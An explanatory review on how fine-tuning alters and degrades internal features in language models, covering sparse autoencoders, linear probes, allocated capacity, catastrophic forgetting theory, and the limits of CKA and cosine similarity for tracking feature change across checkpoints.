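# Measuring how fine-tuning degrades a model's internal features, and whether the process can be tracked across training steps

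## What is a feature inside a model, and what would it mean to track one?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers use it to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, or to make a model better at a task such as arithmetic. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes an input, and therefore also changes the internal patterns that represent concepts, such as a passage being in French or a request being dangerous. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, call these patterns features. They want to know which features fine-tuning weakens, moves or disables, and when during training this happens.

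Researchers can't observe features directly, though, so they have to infer them from the numbers they record as a network runs. Most of the difficulties in the subject come from that inference.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on four separate tasks. The model has 26 layers and a residual stream of 1,152 numbers, so a text of 500 tokens yields 13,000 activations.

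A single number within an activation rarely corresponds to a concept. Most work on features instead assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write it as a formula:

a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) φᵢ

Here a(x) is the model's activation for an input x. The direction of the vector φᵢ encodes feature i, and its length gives the strength of the encoding. The number fᵢ(x) is the extent to which the feature is present in x. The activation for a French sentence about a dog is then the sum of some amount of the French direction, some amount of the dog direction, and contributions from whatever else the sentence contains. Training can turn or shrink φᵢ, which changes the encoding for every input at once, or it can change fᵢ(x), so that the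 same direction is active for different inputs.

How far the linear representation hypothesis holds is an open question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version faces counterexamples. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others arrange the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. These cases are disputed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a layer could produce a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated linear features. The weak version has many supporting examples, but Lee and colleagues observe that evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to another concept or another model. A fine-tuned model is,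 strictly speaking, another model, so a concept that had a clean direction before fine-tuning may not have one afterwards.

Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) named superposition. A space of 1,152 dimensions has room for at most 1,152 mutually perpendicular directions, so any additional features must overlap with others, and a reading of one picks up some interference from the rest. This works because most features are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h indicates feature 1 and a negative h indicates feature 2. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, that happens about once in 10,000 inputs.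 Some overlap is therefore normal in a healthy model and is not in itself a sign of damage.

### Two basic measurements

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Halving the length of either vector leaves the value at 0.96, so cosine similarity alone cannot show that a feature is fading. According to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial features, the typical similarity of two random directions is proportional to one over the square root of the number of dimensions, which is roughly 0.03 for 1,152 dimensions. In that many dimensions,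 a similarity of 0.3 between a feature's direction before and after training would indicate a large rotation, but still far more agreement than chance would produce.

A linear probe tests whether a concept chosen in advance can be read from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations for labelled texts and fits one weight per dimension, so that the weighted sum separates texts with the concept from those without it. Suppose the concept is "this text is in French", each activation has two numbers, and the fitted weights are (1, −1). A French sentence with activation (5, 2) scores 3, an English sentence with activation (1, 4) scores −3, and a cut-off at zero separates them.

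A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" on the same model reached 99%. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Information can also be present when a probe scores poorly. In the two-feature example above, the best linear readout captures only half the variance of either feature, although a simple nonlinear rule recovers about 99% of it when each feature occurs on 1% of inputs.

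### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only the concepts that researchers choose in advance. To find features without a list of concepts, researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

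An SAE works in two stages. Its encoder multiplies an activation a by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

z = σ(W a + b)

The output z is much longer than a. Chopra used SAEs with 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 entries for activations of 1,152 numbers. Each entry is a latent, and because nearly all of them are zero for any given token, z is a sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Every latent j has a fixed direction dⱼ, and the reconstruction â is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent, plus a constant offset c:

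â = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ + c

The directions together form the dictionary. In the original design, training adjusts all of these parameters to minimise the loss ‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Apart from the offset, the decoder has the same form as the formula for features, which is why it is used. If all goes well, each dⱼ approximates the direction of some φᵢ, and each zⱼ rises and falls with the corresponding fᵢ(x).

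An SAE's latents need not match the concepts a model encodes. For example, an SAE whose dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the activation (3, 4) perfectly in two ways. It can use the values 3 and 4 on the first two directions, at a sparsity penalty of 7λ, or the value 5 on the third direction alone, at a penalty of 5λ. The single latent gives a lower loss, even if the model encodes two separate concepts that happened to occur together. Shi and colleagues describe this effect in trained SAEs, where one latent for a combination of properties can displace the latents for the properties themselves.

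Two common SAE variants control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code for each activation and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero.

Researchers usually describe an SAE with a few standard numbers. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces; some researchers report the fraction of variance unexplained instead. A dead latent is one that has stopped activating on any input. Shi and colleagues note that up to 90% of latents can die in very wide dictionaries unless the training includes countermeasures.

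### Feature, latent and label

Features, latents and labels are easy to confuse. A feature is part of the model itself. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and belongs to a dictionary trained on the model's activations. A label is a phrase, such as "refusal wording", that a person or another language model wrote after looking at the texts on which the latent is most active. Chopra, for instance, took existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, and had a language model sort them into seven categories, including code, reasoning and safety. Those labels described latents of the model before fine-tuning, so using them afterwards assumes that the latents still mean the same thing.

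The variance an SAE explains is a poor guide to whether its latents match real features. Shi and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. JumpReLU SAEs, and a TopK variant that sets its sparsity limit per batch, explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary (cosine similarity above 0.8). Ordinary TopK SAEs found 99.9% of the true directions in the same setting.

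A convincing label is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to anything the model uses. In an experiment on the language model BERT, also covered in the survey by Shi and colleagues, human annotators looked for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a given coordinate. They found one in 80% of cases, compared with 82% for random directions and 14% for random sets of sentences.

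### Kinds of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. The training minimises −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ its response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes highly rated responses more likely. Developers commonly apply SFT after pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text, and then apply RL. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes this sequence as the standard paradigm.

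Unlike these, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which weights can change, and developers can combine it with any of them. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called the adapter. Because the original model stays intact, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) could isolate the adapter's contribution by subtracting the original activations from the adapted ones.

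A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. It may already have been fine-tuned. Chopra's base model, for example, was an instruction-tuned version of Gemma.

### Three words without a fixed meaning

Papers on this subject use the same terms to mean different things, and "drift" is the clearest example. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "feature drift" for a change in a feature's direction during pretraining. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a change in when and how strongly existing features are active. Rofin and colleagues mainly measure drift as the average angle between the subspaces that hold most of the variation in the base and fine-tuned activations, which doesn't isolate any individual feature.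 Chopra uses "representational drift" for a drop in the cosine similarity between the SAE codes before and after training.

These quantities can differ for the same feature. If a feature keeps its direction but begins to respond to harmful requests, it has drifted a great deal by Galichin's definition and not at all by Xu's. Clearer terms are "directional drift" for a change in a feature's direction and "activation shift" for a change in when or how strongly it is active. Neither is necessarily a loss, since a model has to change internally to learn to refuse harmful requests.

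"Degradation" also has no settled definition. Chopra uses it for the same fall in cosine similarity. Masip and colleagues use it for a loss of allocated capacity, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a feature's encoding overlaps less with others. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own output. Their paper, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, defines "damage" as a worse score than that of a matched model trained on real text. A workable general definition of feature degradation is that the model encodes a feature less cleanly, or that later layers can read it less well.

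"Scrambling" has no technical definition in this literature. In research on image networks, it can mean deliberately shuffling the positions of features, as in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022). The closest equivalent in language models is a pattern Gupte and colleagues observed, in which information about a concept remained available in the full set of latents but was no longer concentrated in a few of them.

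### What tracking requires

Tracking a feature means measuring it at several points in one training run. An activation depends on the text as well as the weights, so the researcher has to use the same inputs every time. Chopra set aside 100 examples for each of the three larger tasks, paused training every 400 samples, and recorded the activations for those examples at three layers.

Tracking a feature also requires checkpoints saved during the run, because comparing only the first and last models cannot show whether a change was steady or sudden. The feature must then be measured at each checkpoint. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) includes a LoRA run evaluated at five checkpoints, but its curves show only performance on mathematics problems, and it leaves feature tracking to future work.

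To claim that a feature weakened between step 400 and step 800, a researcher needs grounds for treating it as the same feature at both steps. If the researcher keeps the base model's SAE frozen, latent 5,000 has the same direction at every checkpoint, but it may stop activating either because the feature has disappeared or because the feature's direction has rotated. Refitting the SAE at each checkpoint lets its directions adjust to the model, but latent 5,000 may gradually come to represent a different feature. Xu and colleagues initialize each new SAE from the previous one and track latents by number, reasoning that small weight updates change the activations only slightly. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained jointly on several checkpoints, so it learns to match features across them during training.

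Lastly, tracking needs a baseline for how much features appear to change regardless of the fine-tuning data. Any further training shifts the activations somewhat, and two SAEs trained on identical activations from different random starting points can disagree about individual latents. To account for the effect of further training, Gupte and colleagues ran a control from the same starting model, with the same number of training steps and amount of text, and counted only the difference between the two runs. Without such a control, a falling curve across checkpoints may show only that training took place.

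## In what ways can fine-tuning damage a feature?

Masip and colleagues study continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in sequence. Such networks often lose the ability to do earlier tasks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning has the same structure with two stages, first training the base model and then training it on new data.

Researchers usually measure forgetting as a fall in accuracy on the old task, but Masip and colleagues describe it as a change in the feature vectors φᵢ. Fine-tuning can rotate a feature's vector or scale it, which changes its length. Whether either change does harm depends on the other features in the layer and on the later layers that use them. A feature fades if its vector shrinks, and if it rotates towards another feature, the two begin to overlap and their readings interfere. Later layers may also keep reading the old direction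 at the old strength after the vector has changed, which is called readout misalignment. The readout is a vector rᵢ that estimates from the activation a(x) how strongly feature i is present: rᵢ · a(x) ≈ fᵢ(x).

### Allocated capacity

Allocated capacity measures how much of a layer a feature has to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum runs over every feature in the layer, including i. If φᵢ is perpendicular to all the others, only its own term is nonzero and Cᵢ is 1. Each overlap with another feature adds to the denominator and lowers Cᵢ. A feature whose vector has zero length gets a Cᵢ of 0.

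Elhage and colleagues introduced the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proved that the capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions. If a layer holds 80 features in 20 dimensions, their average capacity is at most 0.25 even before fine-tuning, so only a drop from the base model's value can indicate damage.

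Scherlis and colleagues also interpret the score in terms of what a later layer can read. Suppose the layer reads feature i along the feature's own direction, by computing φᵢ · a. If the features vary independently and with equal variance, Cᵢ is the share of the variance in φᵢ · a due to feature i, and the rest is interference.

### A worked example

For example, two features in a two-dimensional space might have the vectors φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0, 1). They are perpendicular, so both have capacity 1, and the readouts r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1) return f₁ and f₂ exactly.

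If training rotates φ₁ by 30 degrees towards φ₂, to (0.866, 0.5), the dot product of the two vectors rises from 0 to 0.5, and C₁ falls to 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8. If training also halves the length of φ₁, then φ₁ · φ₁ and φ₁ · φ₂ both equal 0.25, and C₁ falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.5.

If training instead rotates both original vectors by 30 degrees in the same direction, they stay perpendicular and both capacities stay at 1, but the old readout of feature 1 returns 0.866 f₁ − 0.5 f₂. The table gives the results for both features.

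| Change | C₁ | C₂ | Old r₁ returns | Old r₂ returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | f₁ | f₂ |
| φ₁ rotates 30° towards φ₂ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.866 f₁ | f₂ + 0.5 f₁ |
| φ₁ also shrinks by half | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.433 f₁ | f₂ + 0.25 f₁ |
| Both rotate 30° together | 1 | 1 | 0.866 f₁ − 0.5 f₂ | 0.866 f₂ + 0.5 f₁ |

When only φ₁ rotates, the interference appears in the reading of feature 2, which has not moved, so a researcher who checked only the features that changed direction would miss it. The joint rotation corrupts both readings, but measuring capacity does not reveal the damage.

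### Which damage can later layers repair?

Later layers can completely repair the joint rotation by using the new readout (0.866, 0.5), which is perpendicular to the rotated φ₂ and returns f₁ exactly. Masip and colleagues argue that later layers cannot recover capacity lost to overlap and fading, because a perfect linear readout exists only for a feature that is perpendicular to all the others.

This is too strong as a general rule. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives an example of two overlapping features, "cat" and "happy", that linear readouts recover perfectly. The readout for "cat" has to be perpendicular to the vector for "happy", but the two feature vectors need not be perpendicular to each other. Choosing the readout this way also works in the example above. The readout (1.155, 0) returns f₁ exactly after φ₁ rotates alone, and (2.309,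 0) does so after φ₁ also shrinks.

This repair can make readings noisier. If every dimension of the activation contains independent random noise of size 1, the noise in a reading equals the length of the readout. It is 1.155 after the rotation and 2.309 after the shrinkage, compared with 1 after the joint rotation. Overlap and fading therefore make a feature more vulnerable to noise even where a linear readout can still recover it. Capacity does not always reflect this vulnerability. A feature that is perpendicular to all others and shrinks to half its length keeps a capacity of 1 but now needs a readout of length 2. In a related general result, Garg and colleagues prove that if all feature vectors and readouts have lengths close to 1, accurate linear readout requires different features to be nearly perpendicular.

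Capacity does not account for the possibility of repair because it scores a readout along the feature's own direction, which is often not the best direction to use. Scherlis and colleagues propose an alternative definition that they expect to match the best linear readout. Under that definition, both features in the worked example keep a score of 1 in every row.

Linear methods cannot repair the damage when a feature's vector is a linear combination of the other features' vectors, which must happen to some features once a layer holds more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues discuss three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. Each has a capacity of 2/3, and no linear readout can isolate any of them. A readout that also sets negative values to zero recovers a feature exactly if it is the only one active. But when all three are equally active, their vectors cancel out,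 so the activation is identical to that of an input with none of the three features, and no later layer can tell the two inputs apart.

Models probably hold more features than dimensions, so Masip and colleagues are likely to be right about many features. How much is lost depends on how crowded the layer is and how many features are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that linear readouts can recover every combination of active features only if the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number active at once. Older results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that growth in proportion to that number is enough, but only with a more elaborate nonlinear procedure. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to a linear readout, as a single neuron does, hardly reduces the number of dimensions needed.

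### How training on a new task moves a feature

To find out when training causes these changes, Masip and colleagues analyse a small system that they call the feature-reader model. Its input is the list of feature activations fᵢ(x). It encodes them as a sum of feature vectors, and a probe w turns the sum into a prediction:

ŷ(x) = w · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) φᵢ

The model learns task A and then task B, with a new probe for each task. Training adjusts the feature vectors and the current probe by gradient descent on the squared error ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the correct label.

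Two quantities describe a feature's role in a task. The feature contribution βᵢ is the average of y fᵢ over the task's inputs, and its sign shows whether the feature tends to accompany positive or negative labels. The probe-feature alignment γᵢ = w · φᵢ measures how strongly the probe responds to the feature. If γᵢ for the task A probe changes while the model learns task B, that probe no longer matches the feature.

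For a single input, the gradient of the loss with respect to φᵢ is (ŷ − y) fᵢ w. Averaging over task B and writing out ŷ gives the central theorem:

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼ Kᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

Here η is the step size, and Kᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢ fⱼ over task B, so it is large when features i and j are often active together. The expression in brackets is the average of the prediction error times feature i's activation. A feature therefore moves only if it is active on inputs that the model gets wrong, and it always moves along the line of the new probe. The probe's update has the same form, Δw = −η Σᵢ (Σⱼ γⱼ Kᵢⱼ − βᵢ) φᵢ, so the changes in the features and the probe depend on each other.

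For example, suppose task B uses a single feature with φ = (1, 0). Its activation is 1 on half of the inputs, which have label −1, and 0 on the rest, which have label 0. Then K = 0.5 and β = −0.5. With the probe w = (0.6, 0.8), γ is 0.6 and the bracket is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8. One step of size 0.1 moves φ to (0.952, −0.064), which both rotates it by about 4 degrees and shortens it by about 5%.

### Which features are at risk?

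The theorem implies that a feature is safest when the new task never activates it, because its Kᵢⱼ and βᵢ are then zero and its vector does not move. Its capacity can still fall if features that the new task uses rotate towards it, but this matters only for inputs that activate it together with one of those features.

Weight decay, an optimiser setting, removes even this protection by shrinking every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the data involve that weight. At a rate of 0.01% per step, an unused feature vector would keep only 37% of its length after 10,000 steps. The feature's capacity would fall only if it overlapped with features that training on the new task kept strong, since shrinking all the vectors equally leaves every capacity unchanged. Masip and colleagues derive this risk from the theory but report no experiment that tests it.

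According to the theory, the danger is greatest when both tasks use the same features with opposed contributions, so that a feature that once indicated a positive label now indicates a negative one. The error is then large whenever the feature is active. A feature that is active but uninformative in the new task, with βᵢ near zero, is also at risk, because preserving it does not help with the new task. The analysis by Scherlis and colleagues is consistent with this. In their toy model, the best allocation gives a feature more capacity only while the increase reduces the loss enough, and features below that threshold get none. Fine-tuning can push an old feature below the threshold by making it useless, although a short run may stop long before it reaches the best allocation.

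Fine-tuning with more probes can also change more features. A feature's update is the sum of the updates that each probe would cause alone, and a feature is unaffected by every probe only if it is perpendicular to all of them. In a layer with m dimensions, p probes can leave as few as m − p dimensions for such features. Each later layer of a transformer has thousands of neurons that read the residual stream, so a language model may have no directions left that are perpendicular to all of them.

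Fine-tuning a language model also reuses the existing output layer, whereas the basic theory gives each task its own probe. Masip and colleagues extend the theorem to shared probes. Answers from the old task now count as wrong on every new input, so training pushes the active features away from the probes for those answers. Under squared error, this push grows with how strongly the model outputs the old answer. Under cross-entropy, the loss that supervised fine-tuning uses, it depends on the probability the model assigns to the old answer and almost disappears when that probability is near zero. Forgetting may therefore be milder in language models than the basic theory suggests, as long as the model rarely confuses new inputs with old ones.

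### Testing the theory on artificial tasks

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions with a feature-reader model that encoded 80 features in 20 dimensions. The model learned five regression tasks in sequence, with five probes per task. Each task had 100,000 artificial inputs, in which each feature was absent with 90% probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The model trained for 10,000 passes over the data per task, and the results are averages over five runs with different random seeds. To separate overlap from fading, they tracked the lengths of the feature vectors and also recomputed capacity after setting every length to 1.

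The first experiment compared two extremes. In one, each task activated only its own features. In the other, every task activated all 80 features, but its labels depended on only some of them. The second condition produced far more forgetting, with more overlap and fading, and the old probes increasingly picked up features that were irrelevant to their tasks. Adding probes in this condition worsened the forgetting and the loss of capacity.

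A second experiment varied how many features the tasks shared and how closely the contributions of those features agreed. The forgetting score is the average relative drop in performance on earlier tasks, measured from performance immediately after training on each one, so 0.36 means a 36% loss. With no shared features, the score was close to zero. With all features shared, it was 0.21 when the contributions were identical, 0.33 when they were opposed, and 0.36 when the old features were uninformative for the new task. This ordering differs from the theory's worst case, though 0.33 and 0.36 are close. Masip and colleagues' explanation is that a task with opposed labels still needs the feature, while training on a task that gains nothing from the feature does nothing to preserve it.

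Much of this forgetting came from readout misalignment. A second measure was based on how well linear probes could still read the old information from the changed features. With half of the features shared and uninformative contributions, the forgetting score was 0.26 for the original probes but only 0.12 on the second measure. With all features shared and identical contributions, the scores were 0.21 and nearly zero. The feature vectors in that case had grown by about 44%, so the features were intact but too strong for the original probes to read correctly.

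The result for fully shared features with opposed contributions is harder to fit into the theory. The vectors again grew by about 44% and capacity rose, but the probe measure still showed a 16% loss. Masip and colleagues suggest that training rearranged the features and disrupted the pattern of overlaps that had cancelled the interference. A researcher who tracked only capacity would have recorded an improvement. As Shi and colleagues point out, capacity describes the geometry of the vectors, but it does not determine how accurately a later layer can read a feature or whether the model uses it.

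Adding depth made the damage considerably worse. Masip and colleagues added linear layers to the encoder, so the deeper versions could compute nothing that the one-layer version could not. When the tasks shared features, the added depth destroyed most of the features' capacity. When the tasks used separate features, capacity held up fairly well, but the model still forgot, as the vectors grew and the old probes no longer matched them. The theorem's protection fails in a deep encoder because all features share the weights of the later layers, so training on one set of features affects the others. Masip and colleagues conjecture that depth also favours fading over rotation. Preserving a direction requires all the layers to stay coordinated, but any one layer can shrink a vector on its own, and four layers that each shrink it by 10% leave 66% of its length.

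Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) separately checked the roles of overlap and strength in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*. They trained a nonlinear network on tasks built from 50 known features, which it had to compress into nine dimensions, or five in a variant. For each feature, they recorded the length R of its vector and its overlap S, which is the sum of the squared projections of all other feature vectors onto its direction. Capacity is then R² / (R² + S). They fitted an equation to the changes in R during training. Weak features with a lot of overlap lost the most strength, while strong features held up even when they overlapped heavily.

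This agrees with the account of overlap and fading, and suggests that a feature's strength before fine-tuning affects its chances of survival. Weak features faded even though each task had its own features and the training replayed some old examples, both of which should have favoured retention. However, the evidence is correlational, and the terms in the fitted equation varied between runs, although the signs of the main effects were stable. Wasilewski and colleagues also measured only the strength of the features, and did not establish how much losing them affected performance.

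### What depends on the assumptions?

The feature-reader model assumes that the researcher knows all the features in advance, that each feature is a single direction, that activations are never negative, and that training adjusts the feature vectors directly. Masip and colleagues hope that their qualitative conclusions hold without these assumptions, but some conclusions depend on them more than others.

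Describing damage as rotation, scaling or overlap requires only that each feature is a single direction. These terms do not clearly apply to a concept that a model represents as a circle or a spiral.

The best case depends on training adjusting the feature vectors directly, as the experiment with deeper encoders shows. In a real network, fine-tuning on legal texts could move a feature for computer code even if the texts contain no code. The theory doesn't cover activation shift, because the model takes the activations fᵢ(x) as given. It also leaves out the slow drift that noise in individual updates can build up, because the theorem describes only the average update.

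Non-negative activations increase the interaction between features because they make Kᵢⱼ positive whenever the task uses both features i and j. If activations were positive and negative in equal measure, Kᵢⱼ would be zero for two independent features, and neither would affect the other's update.

Calculating capacity requires knowing every feature, because the denominator sums over all of them. Leaving out a feature makes the others look less crowded than they are. In real models, researchers have to use the latents of a learned dictionary in place of the features. Masip and colleagues did this in a small case study of a Vision Transformer, an image model, and the evidence suggested fading more than overlap.

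The table lists the kinds of damage. The last column is for the case where the feature vectors stay as fine-tuning left them and only later layers adapt.

| Damage | Effect on capacity | Effect on the old readout | Can later layers reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, while the feature's vector is not a combination of the others | Falls for both features | Weaker signal or interference | Yes, but the new readout amplifies noise |
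| Overlap in a crowded layer, where the vector is a combination of the others | Falls | Interference that no linear readout can fully remove | Partly, if the readout is nonlinear and few features are active at once |
| Fading | Falls if the feature overlaps with others, otherwise stays the same | Weaker signal | Yes in an uncrowded layer, at the cost of more noise |
| Vanishing (length zero) | Falls to 0 | No signal | No, the layer has to encode the feature again |
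| Misalignment from a joint rotation | Stays the same | A mixture of features | Yes, completely |
| Misalignment from strengthening | Rises, at the others' expense, if the feature overlaps with features that grow less; stays the same if it overlaps with none | Signal too strong | Yes, by rescaling the readout |

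## What can be tracked without learning a feature dictionary?

Two approaches need no learned dictionary and take less compute, but each misses some kinds of damage. Researchers can compare whole activations before and after fine-tuning, without splitting them into features, or they can track a few directions chosen before fine-tuning began.

### Similarity of whole activations

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between the base model's activation and the fine-tuned model's activation for the same token, averaged over many tokens. A drop in this similarity means the activations have changed direction, but it doesn't identify which features are responsible.

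A few very large dimensions can dominate cosine similarity. Suppose an activation changes from (100, 3, 4) to (100, 4, −3). The vector formed by the last two entries has turned by 90 degrees, yet the cosine similarity is 0.998 because the first entry accounts for almost all of the length. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) documented such "rogue dimensions" in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older language models. In most layers, pairs of tokens at the start of a text had an average similarity above 0.99. Tokens at other positions averaged 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa, so a similarity of 0.6 between checkpoints could mean that a token's activation is no closer to its earlier value than to the activation of an unrelated token.

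Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between inputs instead. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it for neural networks. Let X be a table of the base model's activations, with one row per input, and Y the same table for the fine-tuned model. The researcher first subtracts the average activation from every row, then computes K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. The most common version, linear CKA, is

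CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables of dot products, and it runs from 0 to 1. It is high if inputs that were close together in the base model are still close together after fine-tuning.

Rotating every activation in the same way leaves CKA at exactly 1. If Y = XR for a rotation R, then YYᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying all activations by the same number also leaves CKA unchanged, because the factor cancels. *POUR* (2025), a paper on removing information from image models, proves both properties and presents them as advantages because they let researchers compare networks from separate training runs. When tracking damage, however, they make CKA miss any readout misalignment caused by a joint rotation or uniform rescaling.

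The table applies both measures to two initially perpendicular features of length 1, as in the earlier example. The CKA values assume that the features vary independently and with equal variance.

| Change | CKA | Cosine similarity, only feature 1 active | Cosine similarity, only feature 2 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ rotates 30° towards φ₂ | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1 |
| φ₁ also shrinks by half | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1 |
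| Both rotate 30° together | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Both double in length | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CKA detects the shrinkage but not the joint rotation, and the reverse is true of cosine similarity. Neither measure changes when both features double in length, even though an unchanged readout would then return twice the correct value.

CKA is also insensitive to features that account for little of the variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* shows that the score depends on the square of a component's variance. Suppose one feature has a variance of 100 and a perpendicular feature has a variance of 1. If the second disappears, CKA falls only to 0.99995. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, cite an earlier experiment on trained networks in which removing low-variance components clearly reduced probe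 accuracy but hardly changed CKA.

Small activation changes of any kind have little effect on CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a bound in which 1 − CKA grows with the square of a small change, so halving the change cuts the drop in CKA to about a quarter. Early checkpoints in a fine-tuning run can therefore look more alike than they are.

### How reliable is CKA?

CKA can also fall sharply when little of importance has changed. Davari and colleagues proved that moving a subset of the activations far enough in one direction can make the score small, even if a linear classifier separates the classes as well as before. They tested this on 10,000 activations from an image classifier by shifting one class away from the others. CKA dropped to nearly 0, while a single linear classifier remained over 90% accurate on both the original and the shifted activations. Moving just one of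 the 10,000 points a long way could also lower the score drastically.

They then trained a network to produce whatever CKA values they wanted while preserving its outputs. Its accuracy started at 85.9% and stayed between 85.3% and 85.7% as its chart of similarities between layers came to resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. This shows that the score and the model's behaviour can vary separately, but not how often the score misleads in practice, because ordinary fine-tuning does not optimise for CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) later proved that CKA can approach zero for pairs of models that compute the same function.

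The number of inputs also affects the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard CKA score approaches 1 when activations have many more dimensions than there are inputs, even if the two sets of activations are random and unrelated. For independent random numbers, the expected score is roughly d/(d + n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs. With 1,152 dimensions, that is 0.92 for 100 inputs and 0.10 for 10,000. A debiased version of CKA corrects this.

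A common alternative to CKA, orthogonal Procrustes, finds the rotation that best aligns the two sets of activations and measures the distance that remains. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes tests on the language model BERT and an image network in which Procrustes generally followed changes in behaviour more closely than CKA. Like CKA, though, it misses a rotation of all the features together, because it removes the best rotation before measuring the distance. A fall in similarity on either measure is a reason to look more closely at a checkpoint, but high similarity is weak evidence that individual features survived.

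### Probes, frozen or refitted

A linear probe for a known concept gives a more specific measurement. Researchers can train the probe once on the base model and apply it unchanged to every checkpoint to test whether the original readout still works. They can instead retrain it at each checkpoint to test whether any linear readout can recover the concept. In the two-feature example, the joint rotation would disrupt the unchanged probe but not the retrained one.

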